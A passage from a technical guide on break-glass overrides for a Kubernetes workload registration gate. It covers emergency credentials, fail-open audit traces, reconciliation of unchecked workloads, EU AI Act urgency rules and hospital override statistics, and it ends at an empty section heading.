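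### A credential for emergencies

An engineer could use the override from their everyday account or from a separate one. The everyday account is simpler and adds no extra password to lose. But any program running with the engineer's permissions could then use the override too, and so could anyone who steals the account. Any use of a separate account is unusual and easy to detect. That account should belong to a named person, since sharing it makes it harder to tell who acted.

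The company's single sign-on system may be down during the same outage, so a team can keep a client certificate that works without it. The certificate's permissions should also come from rules that the API server can read locally.

Because the certificate works independently of single sign-on, disabling a departing employee's ordinary account does not disable it. The team should therefore give the certificate a short lifetime, replace it regularly, and restrict it to the few actions an emergency requires. Storing it on a hardware key in a locked place makes misuse harder, but an engineer at home cannot use it if the only copy is in the office.

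### Time limits, alerts and rehearsals

Emergency permissions tend to outlast the emergency. Under control AC-2(2), reproduced in SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, the system automatically removes or disables emergency accounts after a period the organisation chooses.

Ending an emergency account's access leaves its workloads running because the gate acts only once, so the workloads need their own time limit. An automatic stop could, however, restart the outage that the override was meant to end. Stopping at the limit is usually acceptable for a batch job. For a service that customers depend on, the system should warn the owner well before the limit, and someone other than the original user should approve any extension.

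An immediate alert is easy to add, and Google offers one for Binary Authorization. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* describes a detector that searches the audit log for deployments with the break-glass flag and reports each one as a potential threat. This includes deployments by engineers repairing an outage, because an intruder's use of the flag would look much the same in the log. The alert should go to somebody who is not busy with the incident. The override should not wait for the alert to be delivered, since the messaging system may also be down and a copy saved locally can be sent later.

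Rehearsals find the expired certificate or missing permission before somebody needs the override at night. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a change breaks the override without anyone noticing. After a year with no rehearsal, the chance that it is broken is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

If a team rehearses the override yearly and repairs faults promptly, there is about a 6% chance that the override will be broken when an emergency occurs at a random time. Monthly rehearsals reduce this to about 0.5%. Rehearsals add events to the log and may make the override feel ordinary. A team can limit this by rehearsing the deletion of the webhook configuration only on a test cluster, and by testing the single-workload override in production with a harmless pod. Each rehearsal should have a number so that reviewers can distinguish it from real use.

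### Waiving approval but keeping registration

A registration gate can require both that a workload has an entry in the registry and that somebody has approved it. In an emergency, approval is the slow part. Writing an entry takes a fraction of a second, so an override that skips the entry saves very little time and leaves the workload untracked.

The tool that engineers use for the override can write a provisional entry as part of the launch.

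1. It creates an identifier on the spot, in a format that marks it as provisional. The CEL rule has to accept this format.
2. It writes the entry, with the engineer as owner, the way to stop the workload, the reason, the incident number and an expiry time.
3. If the registry does not respond, the tool saves the entry in a second place that does not share the registry's database or network, and copies it over later.
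4. It creates the pod and attaches the same details to it as annotations. Even if both stores fail, the cluster then has a record of the owner for as long as the pod exists.
5. It alerts the person who has to confirm or refuse.

The entry has to come before the pod, because if the tool crashes between the two steps, an entry without a workload is the less serious error.

Every later check has to recognise provisional entries, or they could cause the same trouble as Cloudflare's placeholder bot scores. The stop procedure in particular should treat a provisional entry like any other entry.

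If the second person confirms, the workload can keep its entry until the entry expires or somebody registers the workload in the usual way. If the second person refuses, the operator uses the entry to stop the workload and anything it has started. If nobody replies by the deadline, the request should go to another approver, and the workload should stop if it can do so safely.

### Urgent use under the EU AI Act

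The European Union's AI Act has rules for a similar problem, where somebody needs to use an AI system before completing the required formalities. The relevant articles are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

Article 5 allows police to use real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places only for a few purposes and only where national law permits it. Police must normally register the system in an EU database and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use. Article 46 lets a national authority allow any high-risk AI system into service before the usual assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without that permission.

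| What may come later | Condition | Deadline | If the authority refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, Article 5(2) | A duly justified case of urgency | Complete it without undue delay | The paragraph does not provide for a refusal |
| Authorisation of the use, Article 5(3) | A duly justified situation of urgency | Request it without undue delay, within 24 hours at most | Stop immediately, and delete all data, results and outputs |
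| Permission to put a high-risk system into service, Article 46(2) | Urgency for exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety | Request it during or after the use, without undue delay | Stop immediately, and discard all results and outputs |

The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, added prohibitions to Article 5 but did not change its urgency rules or Article 46. Article 5's urgency rules have applied since February 2025. The amendment also postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 46 was not postponed, but it will probably have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

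The Act defines urgency more narrowly than many override policies do. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, police may start without authorisation only if the need makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. A platform could adopt the same test and require engineers to seek approval whenever they can reach an approver in time, even if the override would be quicker.

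Article 46 also bars the authority from granting permission unless it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An emergency can postpone the formal assessment, but the system must still meet those requirements, much as a workload with a provisional entry must still be registered even though its approval is postponed.

A platform should be stricter than the Act in two respects. The paragraph in Article 5 that allows 24 hours to request authorisation sets no deadline for the decision. (A November 2023 proposal, reported in Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions*, would have allowed 48 hours to seek validation afterwards.) A platform can set a deadline for the decision as well. The Act also treats a permission under Article 46 as justified if neither a member state nor the Commission objects within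 15 days. A platform should not treat silence as approval, because the approver may not have seen the request.

The duty to discard outputs is harder to copy. Stopping a job does not undo its effects, and it may already have made payments, sent messages or started other jobs. The operator should trace these effects and prevent further use of any results, but keep the logs because investigators will need them.

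### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose an internal certificate on the example platform expires at 2am. The gate depends on it, and so does the payments service, which has a copy built into its image. The payments team has prepared a version with a new certificate and was planning to get it approved in the morning. The registry still works. The gate is set to Fail, and the platform allows one engineer to use the override if a second person confirms within an hour.

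| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The certificate expires. The API server can no longer call the gate, and customers can no longer pay by card. |
| 02:04 | An alert on unanswered calls wakes the platform engineer. The API server has refused about 55 launches. |
| 02:09 | The payments team tries to release its new version, and the API server refuses it. |
| 02:12 | The engineer estimates that the gate will take another half an hour to repair. Both conditions for the override hold. The engineer calls the approver, who does not answer. |
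| 02:14 | The engineer unlocks the emergency credential, which lasts one hour, and enters the incident number, the reason, the image and the number of pods, which is six. |
| 02:15 | The tool writes a provisional registry entry that expires at 06:15. It alerts the security officer on duty and the owner of the payments service. |
| 02:16 | The tool creates the six pods. The API server skips the webhook, and the CEL rule accepts their provisional identifier. |
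| 02:19 | Card payments work again. |
| 02:41 | The security officer checks that the image matches the planned release, and confirms the override. |
| 02:43 | The gate is back. The engineer submits an unregistered test pod, and the gate refuses it. |
| 02:55 | The payments team registers and gets approval for its release, then launches it through the gate. |
| 03:05 | The new pods are handling payments, so the engineer stops the six override pods. |
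| 03:07 | The engineer disables the emergency credential and closes the provisional entry. |

The six override pods needed stopping because the gate's recovery did not affect them. Without the last three steps, they would have kept running until their provisional entry expired, and the credential would have stayed usable until 03:14.

If the engineer had deleted the webhook configuration at 02:16 and restored it at 02:43, about 375 jobs would have started unchecked. If nobody had remembered to restore it until 9am, about 5,600 jobs would have started unchecked. Assuming 2% of launches lack a registry entry, about 112 of those jobs would have had none.

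The security officer could also have refused at 02:41, for example because the image did not match the planned release. The engineer would then have used the provisional entry to stop all six pods, and card payments would have failed again until the team got an approved version through the gate. The payments team would have had to check every transaction from the previous 22 minutes.

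## Finding and registering what got through

In the payments incident, the gate's failure policy was Fail, so the engineer knew which six pods had started without the gate's approval. When the policy is Ignore, nobody has a list of the pods that started during an outage without being checked. Suppose launchers register each job before starting it, but 2% of launches lack an entry. If 600 jobs start during a 43-minute outage, 12 of them are unregistered. The recovered gate checks only new launches, so those 12 keep running until they finish or somebody stops them.

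Workloads that got in during a gate outage can also create more workloads. If the gate checks only higher-level objects such as Deployments, a template admitted during the outage keeps producing pods that the gate never checks. A gate that checks pods blocks these new ones, but a running job may already have set up work elsewhere, such as a virtual machine outside the cluster.

### What a fail-open gate leaves in the logs

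For clusters that use Binary Authorization, Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* distinguishes four kinds of event. The last column is a suggestion for teams that want the same categories for a registration gate.

| Event | Did the workload start? | Result of the check | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | No | It broke the policy | Tell the owner |
| Break-glass | Yes | The user bypassed the check | Confirm the emergency, then end the override |
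| Fail open | Yes | Unknown, because the check was unavailable or timed out | Check it now |
| Dry run | Yes | It broke a policy that the team was only testing | Register it before enforcement begins |

If a log recorded the last three all as "allowed", a reader couldn't tell a workload known to break the rule from one that nobody has checked.

Kubernetes itself leaves three traces when a webhook fails open. The first is a counter, apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count, labeled with the webhook's name and type. Operators can use an alert on it to learn that launches are getting through, but not which ones. The counter tracks calls rather than workloads, and may include requests that another webhook refused. It is in alpha, so a later version may rename or remove it.

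The second trace is a line in the API server's log. An example from March 2025 in Red Hat's *OpenShift 4* contains the words "Failed calling webhook, failing open", followed by the webhook's name and a timeout error, but not the pod's name.

The third trace does lead to the pod. The API server annotates the request's audit event, which also records who asked for what. The annotation's key begins with "failed-open.validating.webhook". According to Kubernetes' *validating* (2026), the annotation means that the connection to the webhook failed or the webhook returned an internal server error. The equivalent key in Kubernetes' *package mutating* uses "mutation" instead of "validating". Google's suggested search for fail-open events includes the validating key, so on GKE it should also find failures of a team's own registration webhook.

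These annotations are easy to overlook because the Kubernetes reference page *Audit Annotations* doesn't list them. They exist only if the cluster has auditing enabled. A team should check this by stopping the webhook in a test namespace and looking for the event.

The fault that lets workloads through can also damage the audit log. Red Hat's *Kube API Server Crashes on Audit Log Event* describes a bug, since fixed, in which a webhook failure could crash the API server while it was writing the audit entry. Kubernetes counts the audit events it fails to record properly, and if that count rises during an outage, the list of launched workloads may be incomplete.

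### Routes with no record at the gate

Most of the other routes leave no fail-open mark. The table assumes that the cluster has auditing enabled and logs the creation of pods.

| How the workload started | What the API server records | What the gate records |
|---|---|---|
| The gate was down and set to Ignore | The three traces above | Nothing |
| The registry was down and the webhook's code allowed the launch | An ordinary approval | Only what its code logs |
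| A match condition exempted it | A creation event and a count of exclusions | Nothing |
| A namespace or label exempted it | A creation event | Nothing |
| The gate's own list exempted it | An ordinary approval | The exemption it applied |
| Somebody had deleted the webhook's configuration | The deletion, then ordinary creation events | Nothing |
| One machine started it as a static pod | The creation of its mirror pod | Nothing, unless the gate covers mirror pods |
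| It started before the gate existed | A creation event, if the log goes back that far | Nothing |

Deleting the configuration is the most misleading case because the API server then has no webhook to call, so no call can fail. After the weekend in the earlier example, a search for fail-open events would return nothing, although 52,500 jobs had started without the webhook's check. An error in a match condition also makes the API server skip the call, but Kubernetes counts those errors separately.

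Exemptions are easier to trace in Kubernetes' built-in pod security check, which annotates the audit event to show whether the exemption was for the user, the namespace or the runtime class. A registration gate can't annotate requests it never receives. The only dependable way to find unregistered workloads from all these routes is to compare what is running with the registry.

### Scans that report but don't stop

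Policy tools already make part of this comparison by periodically testing existing objects against their rules.

| Scan | Default interval | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper's audit, version 3.8 | 60 seconds | Violations from the latest run, with older ones in its log output |
| Kyverno's background scan, version 1.11 | One hour | A report on each object that disappears with the object |
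| Google's continuous validation | At most 24 hours | A log entry at each review until the pod ends |

None of the three removes a workload. Kyverno's *Policy Reports* says that a background scan doesn't block or delete existing objects, even under a policy set to deny. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* says that its feature doesn't terminate running pods either. If nobody reads the reports, an unregistered service can keep running for months while every report lists it.

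Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends letting validating webhooks that cover all kinds of objects fail open, then using Styra's monitoring product to find whatever got in during a failure. This is sensible for a missing label, which somebody can add the next day, but it works for a registration gate only if somebody is responsible for acting on each report.

Gatekeeper's audit reports list at most 20 violations per rule by default, although they still count the total. If the gate writes the registry entries, 600 jobs admitted during an outage would all lack entries, but the report would list only 20 of them. The team should take the names from the audit's log output, which gives each audit run its own identifier.

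A scan can also report no violations when there are some. A tester at Red Hat found that Gatekeeper's audit reported none if an administrator set it to read from its cache without first configuring Gatekeeper to copy objects there. Gatekeeper's *performance tuning* warns that when two audit runs overlap, a rule's status may end up listing no violations. Exemptions can have a similar effect. Kyverno marks an exempt object "skip", and Google's scan ignores images on its exempt list.

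One way to catch false zeros is to keep a harmless unregistered pod in a namespace that the scan covers but the gate does not. If the scan stops reporting that pod, the scan is broken.

Even a working scan finds only what its rule can detect, so an invented identifier may still pass. When Kyverno scans existing objects, as described in *Background Scans*, it no longer has the identity of the person who made the request, so operators have to check the audit log to find out who launched a pod.

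### The reconciliation procedure

The procedure below is for use after an outage. It follows from the mechanisms already described, and no published trial has tested it. A routine sweep can skip the first step and compare everything.

1. Fix the time window. It runs from the last launch that the gate is known to have checked until the gate refuses an unregistered test pod. The time of the first alert is too late a start, because launches were already getting through. If somebody deleted and restored the webhook's configuration, the window extends slightly past the restoration, since Kubernetes takes a few seconds to apply a new configuration.
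2. List what started. The list should come from creation events in the audit log, because a list of running pods leaves out jobs that have finished, and those may have started others. It should include new or changed templates and schedules, which can produce pods later. Static pods need a separate check on each machine.
3. Match the list against the registry. The image and owner should match as well as the identifier, because engineers copy configuration files. Operators should read the registry after they list the pods. If they read it a minute before, about 14 jobs that registered and started in between will look unregistered.
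4. Trace owners and descendants. A pod records which controller created it, and the audit log shows who submitted the template. Operators then look for everything the workload's own account has created, including schedules, other pods and machines outside the cluster.
5. Register, isolate or stop each workload. Registering requires a person who accepts ownership and a tested way to stop it, and the entry should say that it was late. Isolating means cutting off a workload's network access and revoking its credentials while it keeps running, so that investigators can examine it. To stop a workload for good, operators have to remove its template or schedule first, or a controller will try to replace it.
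6. Run the comparison again. The outage is over for the registry only when every remaining difference has an explanation and an owner.

The comparison also turns up entries that match no workload. Most belong to launches that failed after registration. Some may come from dry-run requests, which let a client see what a request would do without creating anything. Kubernetes requires webhooks that write outside records not to do so for dry-run requests, so these entries indicate a bug in the gate. Closing an unmatched entry takes little effort, but operators should first check that the workload hasn't moved to another cluster.

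### When to stop first and ask later

Stopping the wrong job can cause problems beyond having to rerun it. A job that stops between sending a payment and recording it may send the payment again when it restarts. Stopping a pod also destroys whatever was in its memory, which investigators may need. A team that loses a night's work to a mistaken stop will probably ask for an exemption.

Let *p* be the chance that a workload is harmful, *r* the harm it would do per hour, *t* the hours needed to reach its owner, and *w* the cost of stopping it wrongly. Stopping first is better when

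*p* × *r* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *r* is $1,000 and the owner will take two hours to answer. Waiting for the answer costs $100 on average. If a wrong stop costs $40, stopping first costs $38 on average, so stopping is better. If the owner answers in ten minutes, waiting costs about $8 and is better. If a wrong stop costs $5,000, waiting is better in both cases. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a registry with current contact details prevents many wrong stops.

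| What the operator finds | First action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A batch job that can restart safely, whose owner doesn't answer | Stop | A wrong stop costs one rerun |
| A new copy of a registered service | Register | The owner and the way to stop it are already on record |
| A job in the middle of changing a database | Ask, and watch it | A half-finished change may be worse than either outcome |
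| A workload that keeps starting others | Isolate, starting with its permission to launch | Every minute of delay adds more to trace |
| An identifier that the registry never issued | Isolate | Forgetting to register doesn't explain it |
| A component the cluster needs | Register | Stopping it could cause another outage |

Automatically stopping flagged jobs can mostly stop registered ones, because unregistered jobs are rare. Suppose jobs last six hours, so about 5,000 are running at any time, and the comparison wrongly flags one registered job in 1,000, or five jobs. If unregistered jobs get past the gate only when it fails at random, and 2% of launches lack an entry, an average of only 0.1 unregistered jobs are running. About 98% of the flags would then be wrong.

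The fail-open annotations make a flag more likely to be correct. If operators compare only the 20 marked launches a day, they can expect 0.02 wrong flags and 0.4 correct ones a day, so about 95% of flags are correct. The team can reasonably automate stops for marked batch jobs and have a person confirm all other stops.

### How detection delay adds up

If 20 unchecked jobs start each day, registering or ending each one within ten minutes keeps the average number running unregistered to at most 0.14. With a weekly review and jobs that last longer than a week, the number climbs to 140 just before each review and averages 70. On average, a job waits half the interval between reviews, plus the time someone takes to deal with it.

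| Time between sweeps | Time to resolve each job | Unchecked jobs running, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 0.15 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 0.56 |
| 1 minute | 4 hours | 3.3 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 4 hours | 13 |
| 1 week | None | 70 |

If people take four hours to act on a report, replacing an hourly scan with one every minute makes little difference. The team would gain far more by automating the easy decisions.

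A large outage makes this harder because all the reports arrive together. If a person spends five minutes on each, 600 unregistered jobs take 50 hours. If launchers register jobs first, a program can match 588 of them and leave 12 for a person, which takes an hour.

The table applies to jobs still running when the sweep starts. An hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-minute job, so the team has to rely on the audit log for short jobs.

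### What a job can do in ten minutes

Ten minutes is a short gap for a stop order. With an average of 0.14 unchecked jobs running, and failures spread evenly, there is about a 13% chance that at least one is running at a random moment. If 2% of unchecked jobs are unregistered, the chance that an unregistered one is running is about 0.3%. Sweeps also work well against harm that builds up slowly, such as the bill for a forgotten service.

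Frequent sweeps do much less against harm that is quick or hard to reverse. In ten minutes, a job can send out 75 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or start 60 more jobs at a rate of one every ten seconds. It can also send payments, delete files or copy a password for later use. Registering or stopping the job afterwards undoes none of this, so operators should also replace any credentials that a suspicious job could have read. Workloads that can do these things need a check before they start, and frequent sweeps are not a good reason to let their gate fail open.

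A platform can limit what an unchecked job can do before the first sweep. It can start every pod without outside network access or credentials, and have a separate controller grant both once it finds the job's registry entry. An unregistered job would then start but could reach little. If the controller or the registry failed, registered jobs would also have to wait for access, so the team would have to keep both as available as it would keep a gate that fails closed.

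## Judging whether the exceptional route has become the ordinary one

Reconciliation deals with unregistered workloads one at a time. If a team finds the same kind of workload every week, each started by override, then the override has become the ordinary way to start that work, and registering or stopping each workload does not fix the cause.

The most useful counts of override use come from hospitals. Their record systems limit which staff can open a patient's file, but staff can override the limit because a patient could die if a doctor were refused access in an emergency. These counts are good evidence of how often and why people use an override, but weaker evidence about harm, since someone who opens a file is usually done in minutes, while a workload started by override keeps running.

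### Patient records in Norway

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and concluded that staff bypassed the normal rules too often and too widely for these cases to be considered exceptions. Checking the logs for misuse was infeasible because they were huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

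Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), gives numbers for a later system, based on two months of logs from Sørlandet Hospital, a hospital trust with 6,576 users. The system opens a patient's file automatically if, for example, the patient has a bed or an appointment in the user's unit. Otherwise, the user can pick a reason from a list, which staff call green-light access. Blue-light access is for real emergencies and requires a typed explanation.

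In August and September 2013, staff used these exceptions 33,577 times.

| Reason chosen | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from somebody treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
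| Emergency (blue light) | 180 | 0.5% |

Only about one use in 190 was an emergency. Most of the others look like office work, which fits the job titles of the people involved. The trust's 588 secretaries averaged 19.9 uses each over the two months, compared with 7.6 for its 452 senior doctors. Secretaries therefore account for about 11,700 uses, more than a third of the total. Sending a file to an insurer at the patient's request is part of the job, but the automatic rules did not cover it.

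Hystad also cites an earlier count from eight hospitals in central Norway, where exceptions made up 17% of record openings in one month and staff used emergency access 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, apparently using the same data, reports that staff had used exceptions to open the records of about half of 100,000 patients. Both figures can be right, because one counts openings and the other counts patients. A platform team should therefore choose one denominator before comparing months.

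### Genetic reports in Porto

Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information to a defined group of health professionals. São João Hospital in Porto introduced a break-glass window in May 2009 to enforce this. Anyone outside the group who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues compared the logs from before and after the change.

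| | Before (18 months) | After (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Openings by the authorised group | 159 | 567 |
| Openings by other staff | 842 | 3,071, all by override |
| Attempts that other staff gave up | None | 2,537 |
| Outsiders' share of all openings | 84% | 84% |

The warning stopped 45% of the attempts by staff outside the group. Those staff still made 84% of all successful openings, the same share as before. Their openings rose from about 47 a month to 70, but the hospital held 2.7 times as many genetic reports by then, so their openings per report fell by nearly half.

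The 2,537 abandoned attempts probably overstate the warning's effect. In 93% of them, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the decline button. The people who overrode most often also gave up often, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some may have tried several times before accepting that they had to override. Someone who gives up twice and then overrides would count as two successes for the warning.

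The reasons users gave suggest that the authorised group was too small. In 834 overrides, users claimed that they belonged or should belong to it. Another 1,008 overrides had a free-text reason, and in 525 of these the user claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have ordered the test. Nobody checked these claims for the study, but a rule that makes doctors override a warning to read results they ordered would produce this pattern.

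### Australia's emergency button

Emergency overrides in My Health Record, Australia's national system of health summaries, were rare but still mostly unjustified. Patients can restrict access to their records, and health staff can override the restriction in an emergency. A 2019 audit by ANAO, the national audit office, found that monthly uses of the override had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% of uses were as intended, as quoted in PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*.

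Those 205 uses were 0.1% of all record accesses that month, according to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019). The article interprets the 8.2% as the share of emergency accesses in which the record had any restriction to override. Patients had set an access code on only about 0.1% of records. If that interpretation is right, most users of the emergency function could have opened the record normally. Their use of it may reflect confusion more than snooping, although Government News reports that the auditors thought some of the uses indicated a potential contravention. Neither the agency that ran the system nor the healthcare providers had notified the privacy regulator of any of them.

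The growth from 80 to 205 is hard to interpret because the system became opt-out in early 2019 and so covered far more people. The 8.2% is more informative. A team can get a comparable figure if its registration gate logs the decision it would have made on each overridden workload. If most overridden workloads would have passed, engineers may not understand when they need the override.

### Drug cabinets

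An automated dispensing cabinet keeps drugs locked up on a hospital ward. A pharmacist normally verifies an order before a nurse takes the drug, but an override lets the nurse take it without that check. The cabinet is a closer analogy to a launch gate than a patient record is, because its override permits an action that may be impossible to undo.

*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that many studies have explored the problem of frequent non-urgent overrides. Some studies attribute these overrides to conflicting written procedures and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits, and poor training may cause both. Another study found that inconveniences such as queues encouraged workarounds, the main one being overrides.

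*Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets* reports a survey of nurses at two hospitals in Qatar. In 37 written comments, nurses complained that the pharmacy was slow to fill prescriptions, especially urgent ones, which patients should receive within 30 minutes under hospital policy. Another 49 nurses disliked queuing, though nearly two-thirds of respondents rarely had to. The survey is evidence of frustration with the normal route, but it doesn't establish how many overrides resulted.

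The review also reports two suggested remedies. Doctors could write orders promptly, so that the pharmacist has an order to verify when the nurse needs the drug. Hospitals could also tie each override to a medical reason for the particular drug, which would help administrators find the underlying fault. On a platform, a team can similarly register tonight's jobs this afternoon, and the override form can include a field for the check that failed for this workload. The review presents both remedies as proposals and gives no override rates from before and after, so the case for them rests on how they would work.

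### Why people keep using the override

A poor normal route is the best-supported explanation, although in the hospitals it was more often missing than slow. Hystad asked a panel of Sørlandet's users to rank the problems with access control. They put the lack of rules that would open the right files automatically first, and the lack of preset reasons that matched why they needed a file second. The panel agreed only weakly on the ranking, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but the counts by job title support it. A registration system has the same fault if, for example, its form requires one owner and two teams share a job, because approving the form faster would not help those teams.

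People seem to override even when they find it a nuisance. Sørlandet's users complained about the number of keystrokes and about feeling mistrusted and watched, but they still used exceptions nearly 17,000 times a month. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, researchers interviewed 17 frequent users of exceptions. Hystad reports that about half called the procedure irritating and the rest said that one gets used to it.

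Making overrides more burdensome can also deter people who should use them. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys of staff who knew the system logged their access. In one, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show it. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they professionally ought to have read. Similarly, a platform engineer who expects an unpleasant interview after every override may let an outage continue. A short form and a prompt, neutral question from a colleague seem better than a long form.

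Poor reason codes keep an organisation from finding out why people use overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an extreme example from two Saudi hospitals, where users overrode more than four million medication warnings. They selected no reason for 37.7% of these and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own reason only 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as one repeated letter. Anyone could dismiss these warnings, and people who see so many probably give reasons more carelessly than an engineer who uses an override twice a year.

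The same carelessness appears at smaller volumes. A third of Rikshospitalet's most frequent users did not consciously choose among the listed reasons. In Porto, each of the three people who overrode most often gave almost the same answer every time for nearly four years. Even so, Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their log were useful starting points for granting access without an exception. A platform team can do the same by reading a few months of typed explanations and turning the common ones into a list. The team should also automatically fill in whatever the system already records, such as the workload and the error, so the engineer only has to explain why waiting was impossible.

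Unread logs are a plausible cause, but none of these studies compared a hospital that reads its logs with one that doesn't. In a Norwegian thesis that simulated access at a large hospital, Magnussen and Stavik concluded that reviewing every log entry was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent was a very large job. At five minutes each, reviewing one month's exceptions at Sørlandet would take about 1,400 hours, or nearly nine people working full time.

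Software can reduce the number of record openings that people have to review. Hystad describes a pilot in Oslo that scored 7.3 million openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. Of these, 150 scored especially high, and managers followed up 29. Yet in surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason, so Hystad questions why the software found so few cases. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, considers log checks ineffective unless the care provider has given the staff who do them guidelines on what may count as unauthorised access.

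Another way to reduce overrides is to narrow what the gate covers. The American Medical Association objects to hospitals that apply break-glass to the records of all their employees. Henry (2025), in *Myth or fact?*, reports its advice to restrict only the records of employees who ask for it, since the extra step takes clinicians' time and US privacy rules don't require it for everyone. A registration gate can't exempt most workloads this way because operators may need to stop any of them. But if the gate also requires a budget code and a recent security scan, it will refuse jobs that lack either one, and an override for a missing budget code may also waive registration. Giving each requirement its own gate and override avoids this.

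### Approval prompts in AI coding tools

AI coding agents have a different kind of check that people also learn to skip. Many ask the user before running a command, but let the user switch to automatic approval. The share of work approved automatically is a different measure from an override rate.

The person who wants the work done can approve a prompt without any outside evidence. A registration gate checks a record, so the user's impatience doesn't affect the result. Automatic approval is also a normal setting of the tool, while an override sets aside a rule that still applies. An experienced user might turn on automatic approval, watch the agent's work and step in when it goes wrong. A team would need to know how often users step in before it could tell whether they were watching the work or neglecting it.

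How carefully a user reviews an agent's commands doesn't show whether the agent is in the registry, with an owner and a way to stop it. A user can read and approve every command of an agent that nobody registered. The platform should therefore track prompts and registration separately, and should never count clicking "yes" on a prompt as registering a workload.

### Measures to track

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
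|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides per launch | Uses of the override divided by all launches | A lasting rise | It can be tiny while nearly every use is unjustified |
| Share tied to an incident | Uses whose workload appears in a declared incident, divided by all uses | Most uses have no incident | Engineers may attach any open incident |
| Share the gate would have passed | Overridden workloads that already met the rule, divided by all of them | A large share | The gate has to keep a result even when it doesn't enforce it |
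| Repeat users | Share of uses by the few people who override most | A few people or one team dominate | Those people may simply be on call more often |
| Share registered afterwards | Overridden workloads with a full registry entry by the deadline, divided by all of them | A very low share | A high share can also indicate a problem |

In the last row, a provisional entry that the override tool writes automatically should not count as registration, or the figure would always be close to 100%. Workloads that end before the deadline should be counted separately. A low share means people leave emergency workloads running without ever completing the formalities. But if 95% get approval the next morning with no changes, the gate is mostly delaying work that was fit to run, and the team should find out why approval could not come earlier.

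Repeat users deserve a closer look. In Porto, three of about 2,300 active users made 394 of the 3,071 overrides, or 13%. One of them went from 47 overrides in 2009 and 2010 to 90 in the next two years. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 100%, but the window existed for only 20 months of the earlier period, so the monthly rate rose by about 60%, from 2.4 to 3.8. The other two overrode less often over time. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the three were misusing the system or belonged in the authorised group.

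*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) tries to separate misuse from ordinary habits in a break-glass log from the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. The method divides users into groups, profiles each user's and each group's behaviour, and measures how far a user departs from their peers. The hospital's experts thought it gave meaningful insights and made suspicious behaviour easier to investigate. A platform could use the method to compare engineers on the same rota, but it would not detect an override that a whole team uses every day, because nobody would depart from their peers.

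A fall in overrides isn't always good news either. In Porto, overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% in 2012 compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether staff had started to override only when they needed to, or had found the information in other programs or on paper. A team that makes its override harder to use should therefore check whether launches under exemptions increase in the following weeks. If overrides fall by 30 a month and exempt launches rise by 30, the work has only moved to a route that leaves less of a record.

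### Forty overrides in a month

Suppose engineers on the example platform use the override 40 times in a 30-day month, during which the platform starts 600,000 jobs. The rate is low, at one override per 15,000 launches, but when a reviewer compares each use with the incident log, only 6 match a declared incident. The other 34, or 85%, suggest a fault in the normal path, so the reviewer next groups them by what the engineers were trying to do.

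| What the reviewer finds | Overrides | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend jobs with no approver on duty | 15 | Approve them on Friday, or add a weekend approver |
| Jobs that the registration form cannot describe | 10 | Change the form |
| Registered jobs that the gate wrongly refused | 5 | Fix the gate |
| Small faults that nobody declared as incidents | 3 | Make an incident quicker to declare |
| No explanation | 1 | Ask the engineer, and look into possible misuse |

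The two largest groups account for 25 of the month's 40 overrides, and punishing the engineers would fix neither. The single unexplained override may still be the most serious, and it is much easier to find once the other 33 have an explanation.

The reviewer has to match overrides to incidents by workload as well as time, because matching by time alone counts coincidences. If some incident is open 10% of the time, on average 4 of 40 overrides would fall within one by coincidence, and the chance of 6 or more doing so is about 21%. Six matches on timing would therefore be weak evidence that anybody had used the override for an emergency.

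### When a rise is more than chance

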